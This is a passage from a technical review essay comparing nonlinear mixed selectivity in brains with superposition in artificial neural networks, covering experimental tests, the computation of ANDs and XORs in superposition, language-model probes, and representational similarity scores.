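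A neuroscientist who presents all four combinations equally often will find that neither feature affects the neuron's average response. For example, the neuron fires on half the trials with feature 1 and half the trials without it. This looks like a clear example of nonlinear mixed selectivity. An interpretability researcher who runs the network on ordinary text will find that the neuron fires on 99 percent of inputs with feature 1 and 99 percent of inputs with feature 2, and that an additive model explains 98 percent of its variance. In this test, it looks like a polysemantic neuron that responds to two unrelated features, which researchers usually explain by superposition.

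Sampling doesn't always push the result in this direction. The table gives the interaction's share of the variance for three kinds of neuron.

| The neuron fires when | Each feature on 50% of inputs | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one feature is present | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| At least one feature is present | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both features are present | 33% | 82% | 98% |

Natural data make the response of the neuron that needs both features look more nonlinear. But this neuron fires on only one input in 10,000. Someone who inspected those inputs would see the two features together every time, and might name the combination and count it as a single feature.

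The interaction term itself doesn't depend on how common the features are. The four-response formula gives −2, −1 and 1 for the three neurons in every case, so researchers should report this term as well as its share of the variance. Estimating it from natural data takes many inputs, because it depends on those that contain both features. If each feature appears independently on 1 percent of inputs, researchers would need about a million inputs to get 100 that contain both, compared with 400 in a balanced experiment.

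The calculation also assumes that the features are independent, which natural behaviour seldom guarantees. If a mouse always runs fastest along one wall, a cell that responds only to that location will seem to respond to speed as well. *INTENSE* (2026) presents a method for measuring what neurons respond to in calcium-imaging data. In recordings from the hippocampus, it attributed about 40 percent of the apparent mixed selectivity to correlations between behavioural variables. Natural recordings can therefore make neurons look more mixed than they are, while also hiding some of their real interactions because certain combinations of features are rare.

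### Designing an experiment to detect mixing

Kaufman and colleagues describe a design that avoids these correlations. An animal hears a noisy tone and must go left or right depending on its pitch. The left choice earns a larger reward in one context, and the right choice does in the other. Each condition is a different combination of pitch, noise and context. The average responses go into a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each condition. Comparing the columns, which are the activity vectors, shows whether the conditions form a flat, additive shape, and comparing the rows shows whether neurons fall into groups.

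Decoding each variable from the population is not enough to detect nonlinear mixing. Kaufman and colleagues mention recordings from the piriform cortex, a region that processes smells, in which a linear classifier could decode both the odour and the animal's position. The mixing could still have been linear, because the same decoding would be possible if each neuron simply added the effects of odour and position.

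A common next step is to train a readout in one context, test it in another, and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of interactions. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, explain why this is unreliable. The readout can still succeed when there are interactions, as long as they don't move any activity vector across its boundary. It can also fail without interactions. If changing colour moves the activity far enough in the direction that distinguishes triangles from circles, a boundary trained on red shapes will put both blue shapes on the same side, even though the geometry is additive. Accuracy may also drop because the second context is noisier.

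Taylor and Xu instead tested for the interaction directly. They scanned 13 people who looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, cats and chairs. Participants watched for a picture from the wrong category in one task and for an exact repeat in the other. Taylor and Xu analyzed only blocks in which neither event occurred, so participants saw the same kinds of picture sequence in both tasks. Within each task, they subtracted one category's activity pattern from the other's for each pair of categories. In an additive population, each pair's difference would be the same in both tasks, apart from noise. If a classifier can identify which task a difference came from, then category and task interact in the population's response.

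They found moderate but significant interactions in both the ventral and the dorsal visual areas, which lie along two routes that carry visual information out of the early visual cortex. The task shifted or rotated the patterns in both, but it changed the relative similarity of the categories only in the dorsal areas.

These results concern voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. Opposite interactions in neighbouring neurons would cancel out, so a negative result would have been weak evidence about single cells. The positive result suggests that neurons with similar interactions lie near one another. The researchers also rescaled every pattern to the same mean and spread before the analysis. Rescaling is nonlinear, so it could have introduced small interactions into additive patterns. The method can't show whether later regions use the interactions.

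### Adding neurons without adding weights

If features share neurons only because the layer has too few, widening the layer should separate them. Widening shouldn't remove interactions between features that the task requires, since additive neurons can't replace them. A wider network might give each combination of features its own neuron (a "grandmother cell"), which would be easier to label but would still have nonlinear mixed selectivity. We therefore need to measure interactions again after widening, and can't rely on whether the neurons are easier to interpret.

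Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) come closest to this experiment in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. Ordinary widening also adds weights, which could improve a network for other reasons. To avoid this, they split each neuron into two or four smaller ones and divided its input weights among them, so that no two parts of the same neuron received the same input. They then removed the smallest weights to offset the extra connections to the output.

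Their main task has a known set of features. The inputs are yes-or-no values in groups of four, called clauses, and the network should answer yes if all four inputs in at least one clause are yes. With eight clauses, the original eight-neuron network answered 78.7 percent of test cases correctly. The researchers doubled the number of neurons in two ways, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

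| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split so that each clause's inputs stay together | 16 | 99.4% |

Even random splitting can help because it reduces collisions, which Kong and colleagues count when one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses. If each input goes to either half of a split neuron with equal probability, all eight inputs of two clauses end up in the same half with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, so collisions become 128 times rarer. But the four inputs of one clause stay together with probability only 1 in 8. With eight original neurons, about a third of clauses, (7/8)⁸, would have no neuron that receives all their inputs. This may be why random splitting helped less than keeping clauses together.

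Before the split, the researchers could see clear detectors in the weights for four of the eight clauses. Afterwards, they could see detectors for all eight. Each detector has positive weights on its clause's four inputs and a negative bias, so it fires only when all four are on. By the definitions used here, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those inputs. Adding neurons separated the clauses but kept the interactions within each one. We would expect this if the clauses had shared neurons because there were too few, and if the task needed the interactions.

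But this example is not a clean case of superposition, because the original network had eight neurons for eight clauses, enough to give each clause its own. Its mixing may have come partly from accidents of training, like the collisions described earlier. The split that kept clauses together also used the researchers' knowledge of the right answer. Results from other sizes give stronger evidence about the role of crowding. With eight neurons, the benefit of splitting grew as the number of clauses rose to about 16 and then levelled off, and with eight clauses, it shrank as the original network got wider.

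Kong and colleagues also measured interference directly. Splitting increased the features' total capacity, a measure introduced by Scherlis and colleagues. It also made the neurons' weights less similar to one another in all but one setting, and both changes tracked the gains in accuracy as width varied. The drop in similarity is partly a result of the splitting procedure itself. Two halves of the same neuron share no inputs, so their weights start at right angles. Halves of different neurons share about half of their inputs on average, which cuts their expected similarity in half before any further training.

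The same procedure improved accuracy on several image-recognition tasks, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the benefit at a given width grew with the number of classes, which fits the idea that crowding was the problem. But nobody knows the true features in these networks, so Kong and colleagues could not check whether neurons became more selective for them. Higher accuracy alone doesn't favour superposition, since nonlinear mixing also predicts that additional, more varied neurons will help a linear readout. Adding neurons was not sufficient either, because control networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights generally did worse when the parts of a neuron could share inputs. All the networks were small, and the study leaves transformers to future work.

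### Combining the tests

No single measurement in the table is decisive, but four steps together would distinguish the two explanations in most cases. A researcher would first choose pairs of features and record the same neurons in two samples, one with every combination equally common and one with natural frequencies. They would then fit an additive model and a model with interactions to each sample, and compare the models' predictions on data left out of the fit. Third, if possible, they would widen the layer, retrain the network and repeat the measurements. Finally, they would carry out the intervention, which removes the interaction component and leaves the separate effects in place.

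If removing the interactions worsens performance on inputs that contain both features, and the interactions remain when the network is widened, the neurons are using nonlinear mixing. If removing them does no harm or corrects errors, and the features move to separate neurons once the network has enough of them, superposition is the better explanation. Some neurons will fit neither pattern. For example, interactions that remain after widening but have no effect downstream could be a by-product of random connections.

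The statistical model needs to be flexible enough to fit the neurons' responses. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, in which a more flexible model revealed far more mixed neurons than earlier methods had. A model that is too rigid can also produce false interactions. If two variables are correlated and the model allows only straight-line effects, a curved response to one variable can look like an interaction between the two.

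Neuroscientists have often carried out the first two steps with balanced designs, as Taylor and Xu did, and sometimes with natural behaviour, as in *INTENSE*. None of these studies compared the same neurons under both kinds of sampling. Researchers who study artificial networks routinely use natural sampling and can widen the networks, as Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 show, but they rarely fit interaction terms.

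In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of a language model with 3 billion parameters. A second model then used the active features to predict what the autoencoder had missed, combining a weighted sum of the features with terms for products of features. This correction reduced the error by 23 percent. The weighted sum supplied 95.5 percent of the correction, and the product terms supplied the rest.

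The small share for products doesn't show that interactions are unimportant, for the reason given in the sampling example. The data were ordinary Wikipedia text, in which most pairs of features rarely occur together. In a later version that trained all the parts together, Claflin measured how much each part reduced the distortion of the model's predictions. The weighted sum alone reduced it by 50.9 percent, the products alone by 8.6 percent, and the two together by 51.9 percent, so the weighted sum already captured most of what the products did.

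Claflin also ran a balanced experiment, with text that was formal or informal and emotional or neutral. One component of the interaction model responded especially strongly to these conditions. When Claflin fixed its activity at different levels, the model's preference for formal and emotional words changed non-additively (*p* = 0.027). Changing the additive part produced no such effect. This is the closest result to the fourth step in a language model, but the evidence is weak. Claflin selected this component from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to the conditions, and could not work out what it represented. The experiment also shows only that the component can influence the output, not that the model needs it to produce correct outputs.

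The evidence from brains still lacks the intervention. Kaufman and colleagues called for causal experiments on nonlinear mixing in 2022, but it is difficult to change the interaction without changing anything else. Stimulating a neuron throughout a task raises its firing in every condition but doesn't change the interaction. With two binary variables, an experimenter would have to raise the firing rate by some amount when the variables match and lower it by the same amount when they differ. This changes the interaction term by four times that amount without changing the neuron's average response to each variable.

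## Can one population of neurons do both?

A population of neurons could use both nonlinear mixing and superposition, by responding to combinations of features and representing more of those combinations than it has neurons. Whether any population does so depends partly on what we count as a feature.

### Is "red and square" one feature or two?

A network shown a red square could represent two active features, "red" and "square", or it could have a third feature, "red and square", active only when both are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues count such combinations as patterns of active features, not as extra features. In their description of superposition, a layer has far more neurons than active features, far more features than neurons, and far more possible patterns than features. Counted this way, combinations need no directions of their own, because the activity for a red square is the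 sum of the directions for "red" and "square".

However, later neurons may need the combination as a separate value. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, give the example of a vision model that detects a car by combining "wheels at the bottom" with "windows at the top". To use "car" in further calculations, the model needs a number that is close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise.

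An additive population can't supply that number accurately. The interaction term of any linear readout of additive neurons is 0, but the interaction term of AND is 1. The readout's errors in the four conditions must make up the difference, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. The best readout, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.25, is off by 0.25 in every condition, but thresholding its output at 0.5 still gives the correct yes-or-no answers. For exclusive-or, the interaction term is −2, so at least one error must be 0.5 or more, and no threshold on a linear readout gives the correct answer in all four conditions.

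Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that linear readouts can sometimes detect each of two features perfectly even though no linear readout can detect their AND, either in the same layer or after another layer of ReLU neurons. The next layer can always compute the AND if the readouts give each feature's value to within a small tolerance, rather than just a correct yes-or-no answer.

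This suggests a way to settle the counting problem. We can count "red and square" as a separate feature if a linear readout gives its value with an error below 0.25 in all four conditions, because only nonlinear mixing makes that possible.

The number of such features grows quickly. A thousand binary variables have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A layer with a grandmother cell for every pair would need 499,500 neurons, so any smaller layer that represents all the pairs must put them in superposition. Pairs suit superposition well because they are sparse. If each variable is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, an input activates on average about 10 of the 1,000 variables and about 50 of the 499,500 pairs.

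### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni show how a layer can do this. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. A linear readout reads the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons that connect to both inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5 percent chance of connecting to each input. A neuron then connects to about 50 inputs and responds to any of roughly 1,250 pairs. About 25 neurons connect to both inputs in any given pair. The table gives the average reading for one pair when exactly three inputs are on.

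| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.05 |
| One member and two others | 0 | 0.10 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.007 |

The errors come from other inputs that happen to connect to the same neurons. Averaging over 25 neurons keeps most readings close to these values, but roughly 2 percent of the pairs with one active member still give a reading above 0.25, so this layer narrowly fails the test for some pairs. But it represents most of the 499,500 ANDs with about a fiftieth as many neurons.

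Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer succeeds for every pair and every input, as long as the number of active inputs stays below a fixed limit. The width their proof requires grows only as log⁸*m* for *m* inputs, which is eventually much slower than the number of pairs. At ordinary sizes, though, it is still enormous. With logarithms to base 2 and no other factors, 1,000 inputs require 97 million neurons, far more than one for each pair. For a million inputs, Shi and colleagues put the width at about 25 billion neurons, which is fewer than the 500 billion pairs.

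Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random positive and negative weights and no bias also works. The readout for a pair of inputs adds the activity of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activity of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only one input is on, both groups have an average activity of 0.40, so the difference is 0. If both inputs are on, the average is 0.80 for the same-sign group and 0.33 for the opposite-sign group. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the required reading of 1. Neuroscientists use very similar layers to explain how mixed selectivity could arise from random wiring. The same neurons can therefore have nonlinear mixed selectivity and hold their combinations in superposition.

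### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

The layer described above receives each input separately. In a deep network, the inputs may be in superposition, and every input a neuron reads then adds some interference. With *d* neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so a neuron that reads more than about *d* features receives as much interference as signal. Each neuron in this design reads about 1/√*d* of the features, so the design fails once the number of features passes *d*^1.5. This means that *m* features need a width of about *m*^(2/3). The abstract of the paper by Hänni and colleagues gives this width, although one of the paper's theorems requires only about √*m* for a single layer. Stacking such layers also requires correction layers between them, because small errors would otherwise grow from one layer to the next.

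Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network that can compute any chosen list of *m*′ pairwise ANDs needs a width of at least order √(*m*′ log *m*′). A layer can store which of *m*′ sparse features are active with a width of only order log *m*′.

The proof counts how much information the weights must hold. There are *m*′! ways to order a list of *m*′ ANDs, and the network needs different weights for each order. For 499,500 ANDs, specifying one order takes about 8.7 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, that is about 1.1 million weights, or one square layer about 1,000 neurons wide. This requirement doesn't apply to storing features, because the weights don't have to specify how one feature depends on others. *Circuits in Superposition* similarly finds that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their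 total number of weights, not their number of neurons.

Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a network that must be able to compute every possible list. A network built for one particular task can be narrower, so the layer that computes all pairs at once doesn't contradict the limit. They also give a design with a width of order √*m*′ log *m*′ that computes any list without errors when at most two inputs are on, so the lower limit can't be raised much.

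### Do trained networks learn to do this?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The weights settled on two values. A typical neuron had a weight of about 0.1 on three-quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 on the rest, in no apparent pattern.

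For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows their activity when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are on.

| Inputs (*a*, *b*) | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

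Readout weights of 4, −4, −4 and 4 on the four columns compute AND exactly. Weights of 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 compute exclusive-or, but these larger weights amplify noise from other inputs more.

Every neuron contributes to every AND in this solution. Training still produced this solution when the layer had enough neurons to compute every AND perfectly with grandmother cells, one for each pair. When ten or more inputs were on at once, training began to favour other solutions, such as adding the two inputs. Sparsity therefore mattered for mixed selectivity as well as for superposition. Newgas made the task somewhat easier by giving extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both members of a pair were on, and by keeping the inputs themselves out of superposition.

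Another series of experiments led to a dispute over whether a network was computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than the obvious solution of handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the result depended less on sparsity than it should if the network were computing in superposition.

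Bhagat and colleagues found a different explanation for the network's advantage in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026). The network's inputs passed through random directions that overlapped slightly, and a connection carried them around the neurons to the output. Together, these effectively added a linear mixture of the other inputs to each target. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, so the network had apparently gained it by fitting the mixture rather than by computing the extra ReLUs.

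Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixture and changed how training measured errors, in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). With squared errors, the network still handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it shared its neurons among all 100. In a simplified calculation, ignoring 50 inputs gives 50 errors of size 1, which total 50 under either measure. Handling all 100 inputs with an error of 0.8 each totals 64 with squared errors, which is more than 50, but about 41 with fourth powers, which is less than 50.

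Shi and colleagues report that each input in this solution used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activity pattern onto the neurons used by another, the strongest output shifted to the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computes with shared neurons.

But each of the 100 functions depends on a single input, so any interaction between inputs in a shared neuron is an error. These networks therefore compute in superposition without using nonlinear mixing as neuroscientists understand it. Newgas's network is better evidence that training can produce both, because its outputs depend on combinations of inputs.

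### Exclusive-ors in language models

In a large language model, we don't know in advance which combinations of features matter. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested a combination the model had no obvious use for. The test sentences were about which country a city is in, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada." Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Marks trained linear readouts, which interpretability researchers call probes, on the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop.

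A probe identified the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks had expected to show the opposite. Because the two variables were balanced, this was in effect the test neuroscientists use for nonlinear mixing. If the population had been additive, the probe could have got at most three of the four conditions right, or 75 percent. The model's activity has 5,120 dimensions and there were only 2,400 training sentences, so a probe could have fitted almost any labelling of them. The evidence is therefore its accuracy on the 600 sentences not used for training.

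Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni suggested that the model might compute ANDs of many pairs at once, which would make exclusive-ors readable as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Hänni and colleagues later pointed out that even random weights could have this effect. But when Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75 percent. A commenter who tried small random networks could read exclusive-ors only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Random weights alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the result.

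Marks and the commenters on the post offered several other explanations:

- The model might represent "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, for instance because both compete for the same attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Any consistent difference creates an interaction that a probe can read.
- Exclusive-ors with "not" might be useful, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether it is true.
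- Early layers might compute many combinations before the model can tell which ones it will need, much as echo state networks do.
- The probe might add up weak signals from many other features, each slightly related to the combination. Marks considered this the most likely explanation.

Only the second and third of these involve combinations the model computes for a purpose. If the first is correct, the exclusive-or is a side effect of features interfering with each other.

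The interaction also seems to be weak compared with the separate features. Marks noted that if the interaction were equally strong, a probe for one feature trained only on sentences without "not" would perform at chance on sentences containing "not". Probes usually generalise better than that. In the model's activity, "Alice" and "not" were among the three directions with the most variation, but their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards. This resembles the hippocampal and prefrontal recordings, in which modest interactions made extra distinctions possible without preventing generalisation.

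Later tests found weaker evidence. When one commenter tested another model on 100,000 product reviews, probes for "Alice" and for positive sentiment were each more than 90 percent accurate, but a probe for their exclusive-or reached at most 75 percent. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, accuracy exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer and at one stage of training. These checks were informal, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test on a recent large model. The claim that language models represent exclusive-ors of *arbitrary* features is therefore poorly supported, although LLaMA-2-13B clearly represented some.

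Even if a probe perfectly recovered the exclusive-or of one pair of features, that wouldn't show that the model represents the exclusive-or of every pair. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, far more than LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions. If the model represented the exclusive-or of every pair, it would have to do so in superposition, and each probe would pick up interference from the others. Tests that use a few pairs and hold most other features constant hide that interference.

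### Separate codes for features and their combinations

Claflin proposes that language models use the same neurons to encode both feature identity (which concepts are present) and feature integration (what they mean together). A neuron that responds to "late" and "party" because it computes something about their combination, such as "fashionable", might look as though it stores two unrelated features to save space. "Late" and "meeting" would combine into something more like "problematic".

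The sparse autoencoder in Claflin's method has 50,000 features, which form about 1.25 billion pairs. The model of integration gives each feature a list of 300 numbers and calculates the interaction between two features from the products of their lists, so no pair has its own weight. Because all the interactions share 300 dimensions, the method can capture broad patterns but not 1.25 billion unrelated interactions.

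When Claflin trained the autoencoder and the integration model together, the reconstruction error fell from 0.275 to 0.162. The features also split into two groups by the size of their weights. Those with small weights contributed mostly to integration, and the rest mostly rebuilt the activity directly. Claflin interprets this as a sign that the two codes are distinct.

The evidence for a second code is weaker than these results suggest, because most of what Claflin calls integration comes from the weighted sum of features, which contains no interactions. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of this additive part. The split into two groups also doesn't show that the language model itself separates the codes, because the split appeared in a second network that Claflin had designed with separate parts for them.

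### Could the brain use superposition?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for superposition in the brain with an automated measure of how easily the images that excite a neuron or a direction can be interpreted. They applied it to artificial networks and biological recordings, and found directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons. They conclude that superposition may underlie robust and efficient representations in the brain too.

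This shows that single neurons aren't always the best units for describing brain activity. But as with sparse autoencoders, interpretable directions could also appear if the brain had fewer features than neurons and didn't align them with individual cells. Comparing the number of recoverable features with the number of neurons is harder in a partial recording, because a few hundred recorded cells may reflect thousands of features that the whole population represents without superposition.

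Neurons that respond to several rare things raise a similar difficulty. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a neuron that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. The neuron might encode each actress as a separate sparse feature, but they starred together in *Friends*, so it could equally represent the programme.

In *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, Barrett and Miller (2026) argue that the cortex compresses sensory signals. Primary sensory areas have many small, sparsely connected cells. As signals move towards the limbic areas, which help regulate the body, they reach fewer, larger and more densely connected cells. Details drop out along the way, leaving a summary that treats similar things as equivalent. Feedback travels in the opposite direction and expands these summaries into detailed predictions of incoming sensory signals.

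Compression in Barrett and Miller's sense differs from superposition because it is lossy, though both fit information into fewer neurons. The brain discards details and must infer them later, whereas a suitable decoder can still recover features in superposition. To tell the two apart, we could try to decode fine sensory details from limbic activity. If even a flexible nonlinear decoder fails with plenty of neurons and data, the details are probably gone. If it succeeds where a linear decoder fails, superposition becomes more plausible. The summaries could also be in superposition if there were enough of them, but Barrett and Miller's evidence about falling dimensionality doesn't show whether they are.

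### When "both" is a precise claim

To claim that a population does both, we have to say which combinations of features it represents, on which inputs, and how accurately. The population has mixed the features in a combination nonlinearly if a linear readout recovers that combination with an error below 0.25 in all four conditions, while other features vary as they normally would. If this holds for more combinations than the population has neurons, those combinations are also in superposition.

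A population that does both can't have the full benefit of nonlinear mixing. Reading 499,500 ANDs exactly would take at least 499,500 dimensions, and 10,000 neurons have at most 10,000. With up to three of 1,000 inputs on, there are also about 167 million conditions, so a linear readout can produce only a tiny share of all possible labellings. The population can still give approximate answers about a very large number of simple combinations, but only while few inputs are on.

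Sufficiently wide random layers meet this standard, and Newgas's trained network appears to come close. Newgas's network learned the combinations because its task needed them, whereas a random layer contains them whether or not they are used. Nobody has made the count needed to test a language model or a brain against this standard. The count would be easiest in a small, complete circuit. A fly, for example, has only about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so the 2,016 possible pairs of 64 odour components would outnumber them.

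## What mistakes follow from treating the two as one phenomenon?

A population of neurons can show both nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Several papers treat mixed selectivity in the brain as a sign of superposition. This can lead researchers to expect benefits, fewer neurons than features, and features they can recover, when the recordings don't support any of these expectations.

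### How the terms became interchangeable

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) write that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", citing the review by Fusi and colleagues and the 2013 picture-memory study by Rigotti and colleagues. They treat superposition separately, as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. But they define a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features, which leaves out the interactions that the 2013 study measured.

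Later papers linked mixed selectivity to superposition. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines mixed selectivity as representing "multiple unrelated features" and suggests that the brain may use superposition. He et al. call mixed selectivity similar to polysemanticity, then describe an emerging view that populations of polysemantic neurons are in superposition. These two claims lead from mixed selectivity to polysemanticity and then to superposition, but the last step reverses the implication. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but that neurons can also be polysemantic without it.

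Two recent papers that share an author, David Klindt, cite the 2013 study for opposite purposes. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites it for neurons that respond cleanly to one feature, while *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) cites it for neurons that respond to several. The recordings may contain both kinds of neuron, but neither citation mentions the study's main result, which was about interactions between task variables.

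### Why packing changes similarity scores

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by giving both the same inputs and calculating a similarity score for their activity. Liu and colleagues ask how this score changes when two systems store the same features but combine them differently across neurons. They use the earlier model *h* = *Wf*, written as *y* = *Az*, and assume fewer neurons (*m*) than features (*n*).

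One common method, representational similarity analysis, measures how alike each pair of inputs looks within each system, and then correlates the two sets of measurements. Liu and colleagues prove that, for many inputs and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the score for systems *P* and *Q* approaches

Σ *Gᴾᵢⱼ* *Gᵠᵢⱼ* / √(Σ (*Gᴾᵢⱼ*)² × Σ (*Gᵠᵢⱼ*)²).

Here *G* = *AᵀA* is a table of the overlaps between feature directions within one system. The formula no longer contains the features themselves, so the score depends only on how each system arranges them. Linear centred kernel alignment, another common method, approaches the same value.

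For example, suppose networks *P* and *Q* each store features 1, 2 and 3 in two neurons. *P* stores features 1 and 2 in opposite directions along one neuron and feature 3 in the other. *Q* stores features 2 and 3 in opposite directions along one neuron and feature 1 in the other. Each table of overlaps has three 1s on the diagonal and two −1s elsewhere. The −1s fall in different places, so only the 1s contribute to the top of the fraction, and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Two networks that share only two of their three features can score higher. If both have a neuron for each feature, and one stores features 1, 2 and 3 while the other stores features 1, 2 and 4, they score 2/3, or 0.67.

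Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations of systems with 1,000 features each. A pair of systems that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the pair with all features in common was more compressed.

They also predict how far the score falls when two systems represent the same features in independent random directions. The expected score is about *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is close to *m*/*n* when features far outnumber neurons. Simulations with 1,000 features and 200 random pairs of systems at each width closely matched the prediction. With two features active at a time, the researchers' rough threshold for recovering the features is about 12 neurons. The expected score at that width is only about 0.01, although both systems store the same features. Above that threshold, the score rose to nearly 1 when the researchers trained autoencoders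 with access to the true features, so the low scores did not mean that information was missing.

The formulas also show that we can't infer this effect just from finding single neurons that respond to several features, because the score depends on overlap between feature directions. Rotating all the directions in a system leaves *G* unchanged, so a network with one feature per neuron and a rotated copy of it both get a perfect score, even if every neuron in the copy is polysemantic. A score can also fall without a shortage of neurons. For 1,000 features with random directions in 1,000 neurons, *m*/(*m* + *n*) gives 0.5.

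### What the prefrontal recordings established

Liu and colleagues motivate their assumption of superposition with growing evidence of mixed selectivity in artificial and biological systems, and the biological evidence they cite includes the 2013 study. To apply *y* = *Az* to that experiment, we have to decide what the features are.

Suppose the features are the ten values of the task variables (four possible first objects, four possible second objects and two tasks). With no interactions between them, *y* = *Az* allows at most 8 dimensions. The researchers estimated 24, so the equation does not describe the data.

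Alternatively, we could count each of the 24 conditions as a feature that is present only in that condition. The equation then fits any set of average responses perfectly, because each column of *A* can be the population's average response to one condition. But superposition requires fewer neurons than features (*m* < *n*), and here there are 237 recorded neurons and only 24 features. The neurons could still represent other features, which the experiment did not vary, in superposition.

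The theorem still holds for systems that meet its assumptions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the only real networks they tested were artificial vision networks. They leave open whether sparse linear superposition describes biological activity well, and whether autoencoders for brain recordings are good enough. They also mention some evidence against purely random packing. Tuning to certain features, such as faces, is very similar across individuals and species, which suggests that some features have dedicated neurons.

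Their test on the vision networks DINO and CLIP is less convincing than the simulations. For most pairs of layers, one network's autoencoder code predicted the second network's activity better than the first network's raw activity did. But the researchers had trained the autoencoders partly to make that prediction, and each code had twice as many entries as the layer had neurons, so we would expect some improvement even without superposition. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, ran a fairer test on toy networks, training a separate autoencoder for each network and using untrained autoencoders as a control. They also report a closer match between image networks and human brain scans, but each scan measurement pools a great many neurons, so this can't show that features outnumber neurons in the brain.

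### Are polysemantic neurons useful because brains mix?

Nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout make distinctions that it otherwise could not. He et al. suggest that interpretability researchers could learn from how neuroscientists have identified such benefits. The argument about readouts also applies to artificial neurons when they respond to combinations of features and a later layer uses those responses, as in Newgas's network for computing ANDs.

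Mixed selectivity doesn't make a linear readout more flexible when the neurons only add or subtract features. Replacing two neurons that carry *a* and *b* with two that carry *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* makes both neurons mixed, but a linear readout can still produce only 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the four combinations of *a* and *b*. Sharing neurons in superposition instead makes room for more features. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that it also improves generalisation or lets a network learn from fewer examples. They describe an artificial student network whose error fell much faster during training when it had a superposition bottleneck, but nobody has shown a comparable speed-up in language models.

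Sharing can also make a network easier to attack. Sparsity usually keeps interference small, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that they all push the same reading in the same direction. According to Shi and colleagues, as superposition formed in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. In a separate experiment with synthetic data, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks on it succeeded. We shouldn't expect these overlaps to help an artificial network just because brains may benefit from mixing.

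### Do neurons with several features show a shortage of width?

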